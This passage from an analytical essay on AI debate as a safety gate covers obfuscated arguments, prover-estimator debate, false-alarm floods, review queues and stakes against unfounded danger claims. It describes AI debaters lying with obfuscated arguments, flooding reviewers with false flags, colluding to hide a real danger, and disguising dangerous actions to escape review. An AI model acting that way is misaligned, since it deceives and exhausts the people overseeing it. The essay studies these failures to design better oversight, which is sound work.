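- **Each knows which cases the other could use.** The politician "highlights" about 0.45% of all possible submissions at random, separately for each economist. A highlighted submission beats an ordinary one, and a coin toss made in advance decides the winner for each pair of highlighted ones. The better-supported economist will have about 160 highlighted submissions, and the other will probably have none. If the weaker economist does have one, the stronger can almost certainly find one that beats it. Some rule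 of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.
- **Each knows only its own cases.** The politician ranks all possible submissions at random, and the higher-ranked one wins. The wrong economist wins with probability 70 / (35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%. If the politician asked for one case from each economist instead of four, this would be 8/40, or 20%.

Let r be the number of arguments available to the right side divided by the number available to the wrong side. When the debaters know each other's options, the error can shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of r. When they don't, the best general bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/r. Extra arguments can even hurt a debater who can't see what the other side has. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, based on rock-paper-scissors, the right side always wins when it holds only the move that beats its opponent's.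 If it held all three moves, it wouldn't know which one to play, and any rule would pick the wrong side at least one time in six.

These guarantees treat every wrong verdict as equally bad, so they don't directly apply to a judge for whom a missed danger is a thousand times worse than a wrongful block. They also favour the side with more to say, which suits a question about historical trends better than one about danger. If an update has one fatal line among 10,000, the proposer can point to 9,999 harmless lines and the challenger to one. Under a random ranking, the proposer would almost always win. A better rule would let the fatal line beat everything else, but the judge would have to know in advance what such a line looks like.

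Finding the best rule is also hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Working out how often a given rule fails is much easier for a problem of the same size, but the problem can be very large. In the economists' example, the rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

### Flaws that nobody can find

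Checkable evidence is less useful when an argument has too many steps for the judge to check them all. The opponent is then supposed to point out the bad step, but it may not know which one is bad. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate this with RSA-2048, the still unfactored number in Christiano's coup example. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. The honest debater relies on this test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

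1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is wrong but can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could repeat the choice on smaller and smaller ranges until it had factored the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere but that it can't locate it.

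This can produce both a miss and a wrongful block. Suppose one update erases the company's records if RSA-2048 has factors, and another erases them if it has none. RSA-2048 does have factors, so the first update is dangerous and the second is safe. The first update's proposer and the second update's challenger both use the bogus three-step argument that it has none. In both debates the honest side knows the conclusion is false but can't identify the bad step. If the judge trusts an argument until somebody finds its flaw, it allows the dangerous update and blocks the safe one.

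The judge could instead reject a long argument whenever the opponent says it contains a flaw. But anyone can say this about a sound argument, so the judge is back to relying on cheap talk. If nothing else decides the verdict, the two rules have these results:

| Long argument | Trust it until somebody finds a flaw | Reject it if the opponent alleges a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sound case for safety | Correct approval | Wrongful block |
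| Flawed case for safety | Miss | Correct block |
| Sound case for danger | Correct block | Miss |
| Flawed case for danger | Wrongful block | Correct approval |

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater might persuade the judge that its proof is much easier to check than factoring is, so the opponent should be able to find any mistake in it. Their more troubling evidence came from debates between people about physics problems. They believe they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected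 enough false ones to support almost anything.

Random checks don't help much when a single wrong step can make the conclusion false. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the judge will miss the error 98% of the time. If it took at least 100 wrong steps to make the conclusion false, the same 20 checks would find at least one of them about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are fairly short or would survive many small errors.

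### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. In their protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each one is true.
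3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors. In each round, an error is an inconsistency between the estimator's new probabilities and the one it gave for the larger claim. In the last round, the judge's answer exposes the error.

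Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One range does contain a factor, but neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a claim that is true, and the estimate will be wrong by only 0.1. If the prover divides that claim's range into ten and repeats the process, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing because it can't find a serious mistake in the estimates.

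Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is sound and complete. Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't gain much on average, even with an obfuscated argument, against an estimator that uses somewhat more computing power. Completeness means that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its smaller claims and its argument is stable.

Stability means that small errors in the parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, even if the errors occur in the worst possible combination. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each had a 25% chance of being wrong, the errors could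 combine so that the majority was always overturned, so ρ is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

A low ρ greatly reduces the number of debates needed in training. If each claim splits into ten smaller claims at each of five levels, the complete argument has 100,000 claims at the bottom. Training needs roughly ρ⁵ debates before it gets a useful signal, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 4 but 100,000 if ρ is 10, in which case the protocol saves nothing.

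### Does obfuscation still threaten safety?

In a post introducing the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stability is needed "for usefulness, but not for safety". On this view, obfuscation now harms only completeness, because an honest prover with an unstable argument may fail to establish a true claim, but a dishonest one still can't benefit from a false claim.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the post, but doubted that it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen them as a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without also rejecting good arguments, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She also pointed out that the stability condition rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate,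 including proofs that need every step to be correct. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, replied that the result should still significantly change the views of most people who know about the problem.

The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. Barnes's point seems more important for deciding whether to allow an action, because rejecting arguments is easy and a good gate also has to let safe actions through.

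Soundness also requires the two debaters to have similar knowledge and abilities, as Irving explained in the same discussion. A stronger or very different prover could steer the argument toward claims where the estimator can't defend its estimates. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of smaller claims per step. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, which is more useful in training than when a single verdict could allow a catastrophe.

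### Safe actions without a proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol "errs on the side of safety" when an argument is unstable, because it rejects what the prover says. Whether that is safe depends on who the prover is. Rejecting the proof blocks the action if the proposer has to prove it safe, but allows the action if the challenger has to prove it dangerous, even if the challenger's warning is true.

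The stability condition also favours claims of danger, because a challenger needs to show only one catastrophic consequence. If the challenger's evidence has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 1% chance of changing, so ρ is at most 1 for that step. If a proof of safety has to cover ten parts, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 10% chance of changing, so ρ is 10. A safety argument that requires many things to be true is therefore likely to fail the condition even if all of them are. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable, but they leave open how often such evidence exists in practice.

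Suppose the proposers in the invented deployment can give a stable proof for 80% of safe actions, and the protocol never accepts a false proof. If every action needs a proof, the judge blocks the other 20%, or about 2,000 safe actions a day. That is twice the loss from allowing everything. The two losses are equal only if about 90% of safe actions have a stable proof. Requiring proof makes more sense for harms so grave that the judge would otherwise block every action, because the judge can then allow the safe actions that have proofs.

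A less demanding rule is to require a proof of safety only when the challenger flags an action. This works very well with the honest challenger, which flags about 500 safe actions a day. The proposers prove 400 of them safe and the judge blocks the other 100, so the daily loss is 100 units, with no misses. But a challenger that gains from blocks will flag everything, and the loss rises to about 2,000 units again. That challenger can veto every safe action whose proposer can't prove it safe, without winning any argument about danger. The judge also has to hold 10,000 debates a day, more than most reviewers could handle.

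## What false alarms cost, and how a flood of them stops review

A false alarm uses up reviewers' time even when nobody believes it, because someone has to check whether it is true. False alarms can also make people distrust later warnings. If developers train a model on the verdicts, the model may stop giving useful answers that are easy to attack. The losses counted so far in the invented deployment include none of these harms, only the value lost when the judge blocks safe actions.

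### Four separate costs

Each wrongful block loses only 1 unit in the example, but small losses add up when a warning affects many people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-based tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so people probably spent most of those hours under false warnings.

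Reviewing takes time even when the reviewer reaches the right answer. From April 2019 until the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, paid outsiders to report security flaws. They stopped because fake and AI-generated reports were overwhelming their small team, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, complained in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg* that bad reports sometimes took "a long time to debunk" and that their senders would "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad". ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* recalls his earlier warning that a person has to assess every report and that the better a false one looks, the longer it takes to discard. An AI debater could make all its flags look good, so that each false one would take longer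 to discard.

Distrust does harm only if it goes too far. A judge who gives each flag only a 0.2% chance of being true has already allowed for the 500 false alarms a day. Distrust goes too far when a reviewer dismisses a flag without reading it, or holds one challenger's false alarms against another challenger.

False alarms can also distort training, which is harder to see. Suppose a model can answer a request with a detailed plan worth 10 units to the user or a vague one worth 2, and both are safe. The model's reward is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The challenger raises a false alarm about the detailed plan and wins half the votes, but it wins only a tenth of them against the vague plan. The model therefore gets a reward of 0.5 for the detailed plan and 0.9 for the vague one, so training pushes it towards vague answers. Users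 lose 8 units per request, but the challenger has less to flag, so the false-alarm rate falls and the system appears to have improved. Developers would notice the problem only if they also measured how useful the answers were. If they could, adding more than 0.05 to the reward for each unit of usefulness would give the detailed plan the higher reward.

### How many flags reviewers can check

Suppose the company hires specialists who can always tell the true flag from the 500 false ones, which is a generous assumption. Each review takes 20 minutes, and an hour of their time costs 1 unit. Reviewing the honest challenger's flags then takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. The reviews are worthwhile because they cut the daily loss from 500 units to 167.

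A challenger that gains from every block will flag all 10,000 actions, and reviewing them takes about 3,333 hours a day, or the work of 417 people. Those reviews cost more than three times the loss from the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. If the company can afford only 500 reviews and picks the flags at random, the specialists have a 5% chance of examining the one real danger.

| Judge's rule | Daily loss, honest challenger | Daily loss, challenger that flags everything |
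|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Block every flagged action | 500 | 9,999 |
| Review every flag | 167 | 3,333 |
| Review 500 at random, allow the rest | 169 | 1,117 |
| Review 500 at random, block the rest | 168 | 9,666 |

Each review costs a third of a unit. Reviewing one of the honest challenger's flags usually saves a safe action worth 1 unit. When the challenger flags everything, the judge would allow the action without a review, so a review saves only 0.1 units on average (a 0.01% chance of preventing a 1,000-unit loss), which is less than it costs. If the challenger always flags the dangerous action, reviewing every flag is worthwhile up to about 3,000 flags a day, a false-alarm rate of about 30%. Without reviews, acting on flags is worthwhile only up to a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

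During a flood, the specialists reach only one flag in 20, and the judge's default determines what happens to the other flagged actions. If unreviewed actions go ahead, the flood hides the true flag. If they wait or the judge blocks them, the flood stops safe work. The danger also exists outside debates. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that attackers can exploit the false positives of AI safety filters to deny service to legitimate users.

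### Why the queue keeps growing

The judge could keep every unreviewed flag in a queue instead of deciding without a review. If a flags arrive each day and reviewers can handle c, the backlog after t days is (a − c)t whenever a is greater than c. With 10,000 arrivals and 500 reviews a day, the backlog grows by 9,500 flags a day, which is 19 days' work. Each day of flooding therefore adds 19 days to the wait for a new flag, and after ten days the wait is more than six months. The queue keeps growing for as long as the flood lasts, because the reviewers are already working at full capacity.

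In the earlier security patch example, where the chance of an intrusion is 3% a day, a 19-day wait for review would give intruders about a 44% chance of getting in before the patch is installed.

A team also needs some spare capacity on ordinary days. Seven people working round the clock can review 504 flags a day, slightly more than the 501 that the honest challenger raises. But flags don't arrive evenly, and reviewers can't use a quiet hour to review flags that haven't arrived yet. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and reviews that vary in length, the average wait is about eight hours. Adding an eighth person raises capacity to 576 flags a day and cuts the average wait to about 12 minutes.

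Spare capacity matters even more after an attack. Suppose the challenger flags everything for one day and then goes back to 501 flags a day. The team of eight starts the next day with a backlog of about 9,400 flags and can clear only 75 of them a day on top of the new ones. It would take about four months to recover, and the team of seven would take almost nine years.

### Which flags to review first

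Penalties may discourage a flood of false alarms, but once one has started, the damage depends partly on the order in which reviewers check the flags. In this comparison, reviewers can check 500 of 10,000 flags, and unreviewed actions go ahead at the end of the day.

| Review order | Chance of examining the true flag | How a debater can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5% if flags arrive in random order, zero if the true one comes last | Send false flags early |
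| Random | 5% | Flag the same action repeatedly, if repeats count |
| Priority by the harm the challenger claims | 5% if the challenger calls every action catastrophic | Exaggerate |
| Priority by what the action can affect | 60%, if a quick check puts the dangerous action in the top 500 that often | Disguise a dangerous action as a minor one |

Reviewing flags in the order they arrive rewards whoever sends them fastest. A challenger secretly working with the proposer could flag the dangerous action last and still say it gave a warning. Random review prevents this, provided the judge counts each action only once. At a 5% review rate, though, it prevents an average of only 50 units of damage a day and causes a loss of 167.

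Priority review is much better if the ranking depends on things the challenger can't change, such as which systems an action can reach. At the assumed 60%, it prevents 600 units of damage a day for the same 167 hours. But during a flood nobody reviews low-ranked actions, so a proposer with a bad plan will try to get a low rank for it. Setting aside 100 of the 500 reviews for random picks would give such an action about a 1% chance of review. That is a weak safeguard, but without it the proposer would know that the action would not be reviewed.

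If there are several challengers, the judge can also divide the reviews equally among them. Suppose an honest challenger raises 501 flags, one of them true, and another challenger flags everything. If each gets 250 reviews, the judge has about a 50% chance of reviewing the honest challenger's true flag. This works only if one challenger can't pose as several.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have long dealt with floods of alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

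Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient with unusually weak heart signals produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure could be quite different in another month.

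True alarms often needed no response either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. A reviewer who learned to ignore this alarm would usually be right, but would miss the life-threatening episodes.

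Many of the false alarms were avoidable. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the monitor's seven electrical signals showed a heartbeat, but the software didn't use all seven. A judge might similarly be able to dismiss many flags quickly using information it already has.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do describe a patient who died after several alarms for a low heart rate that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms dull the staff's response, had contributed to the death. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that reacting to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. But according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers lack evidence on exactly how alarm fatigue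 depends on the number of alarms, and they don't agree on how to measure the fatigue. A company therefore can't use the hospital figures to work out how many false flags its reviewers can handle before they start to miss true ones.

### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

Tornado researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect more directly. In this effect, false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. The researchers usually measure the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, which differs from the false-alarm rate. The honest challenger's false-alarm rate is only 5%, but its false-alarm ratio is 99.8%, compared with about 75% for US tornado warnings.

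In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. They had no data on how people responded to warnings, so distrust of warnings is only a likely explanation for the higher casualties.

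Later studies of behaviour disagree. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. But their estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted, and most thought their area had few or none. This is puzzling if distrust explains the inaction, because people would be losing trust over false alarms they hadn't noticed. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

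Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and did not find that false alarms made them less likely to act on tornado warnings. A county's actual false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that proved false, did not predict whether people reported taking protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report it. But the average ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, so the surveys are weak evidence about what happens when false alarms are rare. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* also found no significant effect among 419 people in Japan who had received a heavy-rain warning in 2023, though a sample that small could miss a modest effect.

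Surveys of false alarms have a weakness, because places with many false alarms may differ in other ways too. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this with an experiment on 2,000 people in the UK. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a forecast and said how much of their 500 points they would pay for protection against an extreme season. In the first nine rounds, one group had false alarms 48% of the time and a comparison group 13% of the time. In the tenth, both groups received accurate forecasts. After a warning in that round, the first group offered an average of 305 points, about 8% less than the comparison group's 330. The probability stated in the forecast affected offers more than past false alarms did.

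This experiment is the best evidence that false alarms cause distrust, and it suggests that the effect is small, at least over a few rounds with little at stake. Explaining false alarms may make it smaller still. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, though a high false-alarm ratio can weaken the response over time. Reviewers would probably also benefit from seeing an estimated probability with each flag and learning afterwards why a false one was raised.

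### Human and automated judges

Tornado warnings are rare enough that people have time to recover between them. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged about 13 warnings in five years, whereas the hospital monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. A reviewer flooded with danger claims is more like the nurse, so the weak results for tornadoes are not very reassuring.

At 20 minutes a flag, a reviewer who works eight hours sees 24 flags a day. With the honest challenger, the reviewer sees a true flag about once every 21 working days. If the challenger flags everything and the company picks flags to review at random, that falls to about once every 417 working days, and few people would stay alert that long. If tired reviewers overlook one in five of the honest challenger's true flags, the missed catastrophes cause an average loss of 200 units a day, more than the 167 units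 spent on reviewing.

The studies of hospital heart monitors and tornado warnings may understate the problem for human judges, because those false alarms weren't meant to wear people out and a debater's might be. A debater could choose the false flags that take longest to dismiss. If that doubled the review time to 40 minutes per flag, the company could check only half as many.

An automated judge doesn't get tired. If its model stays the same and it reviews each flag separately, earlier false alarms don't affect how it handles the next one. It can also work much faster than a human reviewer. At 20 seconds a flag, it could review 10,000 flags in about 56 hours of computing, or within a day on three machines. But an AI challenger can also produce flags quickly, so the judge can still run out of capacity.

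Automated judges can also learn to distrust flags. If developers train one on the honest challenger's flags and count every error equally, it can be right 99.8% of the time by dismissing them all, but it will then miss every catastrophe. Counting a miss as 1,000 times worse than a wrongful block removes the reward for this. A judge that sees a record of past false alarms may also become too sceptical, but studies of nurses and householders can't show how large that effect would be. If all the automated reviewers are copies of one model, when one wrongly dismisses a true flag, the others probably will too.

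## Penalties and stakes for unfounded danger claims

A challenger that gains from every block and risks nothing will flag every action. To prevent this, the judge can demand a stake, which the challenger forfeits if an audit finds its flag false. The stake has to be large enough to make lying unprofitable but small enough that the challenger still reports dangers it can't prove.

### How large the stake must be

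Suppose the judge blocks every flagged action, and the challenger gains G from each block that stands. The judge audits each flag with probability a. If an audit shows that the action is safe, the judge lifts the block and the challenger loses a stake of S. Otherwise, the block stands. For now, assume that audits are always right.

A challenger that flags an action it knows to be safe gains G with probability 1 − a and loses S with probability a. This doesn't pay if aS is at least (1 − a)G, so the judge needs

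S ≥ (1 − a)G / a.

If the judge audits 10% of flags, S must be at least 9G. If it audits 1%, S must be at least 99G.

Usually the challenger isn't certain. If it thinks the action has probability q of being catastrophic, it flags when

qG + (1 − q)[(1 − a)G − aS] > 0,

which rearranges to

q > (aS − (1 − a)G) / (a(S + G)).

Ideally, this cutoff would match the judge's own blocking threshold of about 0.1%. If 10% of flags are audited, that requires a stake of 9.01G.

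The table applies the formula to the invented deployment, with a challenger that aims to get actions blocked but has the same information as the honest one. It can identify about 9,500 of the day's actions as safe, and it assigns each of the other 501 a 0.2% chance of being catastrophic. The judge audits 10% of flags, and each audit counts as a loss of a third of a unit, the same as a specialist's review.

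| Stake | Challenger flags if it thinks the chance of danger is above | Flags per day | Judge's daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8G | No minimum (it flags everything) | 10,000 | 9,332 |
| 9.01G | 0.1% | 501 | 467 |
| 10G | 9% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20G | 52% | 0 | 1,000 |

Raising the stake by 11%, from 9.01G to 10G, stops the challenger from flagging any of the 501 suspicious actions, including the catastrophic one. At a stake of 20G, it would not flag even an action that it estimated had a 50% chance of being catastrophic.

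In this example, only stakes between 9G and about 9.02G stop the lies while keeping the useful warnings. The judge would have to know G very precisely to set a stake in that range. If it sets the stake at 9.01G and the challenger values a block 0.2% more than the judge thinks, the challenger flags everything. The audit rate matters as much. At an audit rate of 9.9%, the challenger flags everything, and at 11%, the cutoff rises to about 9%.

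If the judge audits every flag, no false block stands, so lying gains nothing. The cutoff becomes S / (S + G), and the stake that matches the judge's threshold is only G/1,000. The judge can now be wrong about G by nearly a factor of two without losing the 501 useful flags. The daily loss falls to 167 units, all of it from audits. A large stake would still do harm, since a stake equal to G would put the cutoff at 50%.

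### When audits are wrong

Some audits will dismiss real dangers. The judge then lifts a correct block and takes the stake of a challenger that was right. If this happens in a share e of the audits of dangerous actions, the earlier cutoff is divided by 1 − e. With a stake of 10G and e at 50%, the cutoff doubles from 9% to 18%. With a stake of 20G, the cutoff rises above 100%, so the challenger stays silent even when it is certain of a catastrophe.

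An audit may never detect a danger that only the debaters understand. For such a danger e is 1, and the challenger earns exactly as much from a true warning as from a lie, so any stake that deters the lie also deters the warning.

The opposite mistake, confirming a false flag, weakens the penalty. If audits wrongly confirm 20% of the false flags they check, auditing 10% of flags catches only 8% of false flags, and the minimum stake rises from 9G to 11.5G.

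### Challengers with too little to lose

A stake deters only a challenger that can pay it. If the most a challenger can lose is 4G, the judge has to audit at least 20% of its flags to deter it. A stake can also fail when a challenger raises many flags at once. Suppose a challenger has 9.01G in total and flags 10,000 actions before the first audit is finished. Audits will catch about 1,000 false flags, but the challenger can pay for only one of them, and about 9,000 actions will stay blocked.

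The judge can prevent this by collecting a stake for every flag in advance. But then an honest challenger needs about 4,500G to raise its 501 flags, and one with only 1,000G can raise at most 110 at a time.

The stake is hardest on a challenger with no interest in blocks, because it lacks the gains from blocks that make up for a biased challenger's forfeited stakes. About 50 of its 501 daily flags go to audit and nearly all of those turn out to be false, so it loses about 450G a day and would do better to raise no flags.

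An AI debater has no money to stake, but developers can subtract S from its reward during training, which makes the model less likely to raise similar flags. After training, a penalty doesn't change the behaviour of a fixed model unless the model already acts to keep its score high.

Training is also too noisy for such a finely balanced penalty. With a stake of 9.01G and audits of 10% of flags, a lie loses only G/1,000 on average, while the reward for a single lie is either G or −9.01G. The model would have to tell about 9 million lies before the random error in the average shrank to G/1,000. Developers can avoid this by training on cases where they already know the answer, so that they can check every flag, but those cases can include only the kinds of danger they know about.

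### Penalties for weak lawsuits

Courts have a similar problem with people who sue on weak grounds. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, argue that plaintiffs who lose should pay a penalty, contrary to common practice in the United States. If winning brings an award x, losing brings a penalty y and a trial costs the plaintiff c, it is worth suing only when the probability of winning is above

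(y + c) / (x + y).

With no trial costs, this is the flagging cutoff for a judge who audits every flag, with x as G and y as S.

One proposal is to penalize plaintiffs who lose and raise the award to those who win, so that potential injurers still have as much to fear. Suppose half of injured people have a 30% chance of winning in court and half have an 80% chance. A trial costs each side $20,000, and the award is $100,000. Both groups will sue, and an injury costs the defendant an average of $75,000. If the award rises to $174,000 and losing plaintiffs pay $46,000, those with weaker cases no longer gain by suing. There are then half as many trials, but the defendant's average cost is still $75,000, so the deterrent is just as strong. A penalty of about $14,300 with no increase in the award would also keep the weaker cases out of court, but the defendant's average cost would fall to about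 $49,000, giving potential injurers less reason to be careful.

The judge can copy this by paying the challenger a reward R whenever an audit confirms a danger. The cutoff becomes

q = (aS − (1 − a)G) / (a(S + G + R)).

With audits of 10% of flags, a stake of 19G and a reward of 9,990G put the cutoff at 0.1%. The judge also has far more room for error in setting the stake, since any amount between 9G and about 29G would now stop the lies and keep the 501 useful flags. At 19G, even a challenger with no interest in blocks comes out slightly ahead, earning an average of 999G a day in rewards and losing 950G in forfeited stakes. This change to the basic penalty helps more than any other, provided that nobody can create dangers to collect the reward.

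The comparison with lawsuits has a serious weakness for unproved warnings, because a penalty for losing discourages claims that are hard to prove, whether or not they are true. Some of Polinsky and Rubinfeld's weak plaintiffs have true claims but have lost the receipt that would prove them. Polinsky and Rubinfeld also set aside limits on what plaintiffs can pay, and without such limits their argument implies that awards and penalties should be as high as possible.

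### Chilled warnings

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) examines how strong the evidence should be before a court holds someone liable. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also leads to more mistaken verdicts, and fear of these can discourage useful behaviour. For example, doctors who fear malpractice suits may avoid high-risk patients. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In a debate, penalties for unfounded danger claims could similarly discourage honest warnings.

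Kaplow criticises the usual standard in American civil cases, that a claim must be more likely true than not. No sensible doctor would use a 50% probability of illness as the threshold for every treatment, regardless of how much it could help the sick or harm the healthy. The same standard would be a poor test for flags. If the judge takes the stake whenever the danger was less likely than not, it will punish nearly every flag that it was right to act on, because the honest challenger's flags each have only a 0.2% chance of being right.

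Kaplow considers the medical comparison fairly close for rules that regulate future conduct, but much less close for rules that shape what people do beforehand. A judge that uses stakes does both, because it decides whether to block the action and its penalties affect which warnings it hears later. It therefore needs one standard of evidence for keeping a block and another for confiscating a stake.

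Suppose the judge takes the stake only when an audit clearly rules out the danger, and half the audits of false flags are inconclusive. If the judge leaves unresolved blocks in place, auditing 10% of flags catches only 5% of the lies, and the minimum stake rises to 19G. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* treats the standard of proof, enforcement effort and the size of the sanction as choices that affect one another. The judge's standard, audit rate and stake also affect one another.

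Penalties may deter AI debaters from giving valid warnings more easily than they deter people. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can still tell a justified risk from a reckless one. Penalizing a model during training makes it less likely to repeat what it did before the penalty, but may also make it avoid similar claims that are justified. A model that loses reward for several false warnings about network permissions may stop mentioning network permissions altogether.

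### Bonds against delay

Blockchain systems already require people who dispute a claim to put up a stake. Arbitrum processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and then posts claims about the results to Ethereum. Ethereum can't verify these claims, so anyone can dispute one within about seven days. A dispute delays everyone's withdrawals, which gives an attacker a reason to start one without grounds.

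In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe how an attacker could exploit Arbitrum's first system, in which each party could fight only one dispute at a time. The attacker opens N accounts, backs a false claim with one and the true claim with the rest. The accounts backing the true claim then lose to the other account in turn, as slowly as possible, before any honest party gets to dispute the false claim. With N stakes, the attacker can cause a delay of about 2N dispute periods. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part.

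BoLD, the replacement, has run on Arbitrum's main network since February 2025. It ties each stake to a complete history of the computation instead of to a person, so all honest parties defend the same claim and can continue each other's work. Extra disputes no longer add to the delay.

Arbitrum based the main stake, called a bond, on the harm a dispute does. In October 2024 its users had about $3.4 billion they might want to withdraw. If they could earn 5% a year on it elsewhere, an extra week's delay would cost them about $3.27 million. The recommended bond for posting a claim is 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. A judge in an AI debate could set stakes the same way, because it is more likely to know how much harm a wrongful block does than how much a debater gains from one. However, a stake equal to the harm won't deter an attacker that gains more than that.

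Smaller bonds at later stages make attacking more expensive than defending. Arbitrum calculates that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are very high. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would be safer, but would require a bond of a million ether, about $2.56 billion at the time, to open a challenge. Honest parties must post the same bonds as attackers, so Arbitrum lets them pool their money.

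*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes another way for a party short of money to defend a true claim against many challengers. The defender uses its winnings from one round of disputes to pay for the bonds in the next. If the number of disputes doubles each round, a defender that starts with one dispute can answer about 1,000 challengers in ten rounds. A proposer facing many false flags could use forfeited stakes in the same way.

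But blockchain disputes resemble danger claims only to a limited extent. Arbitrum's disputes are about a calculation with one correct result, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which Ethereum checks. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* can therefore promise that a party who backs the correct claim will always win and get its bond back. The honest challenger in the invented deployment would lose about 499 audits out of 500, because it reports small probabilities of danger. Bonds suit a dispute about whether a line of code switches off an alarm much better than a forecast of what will happen if it does.

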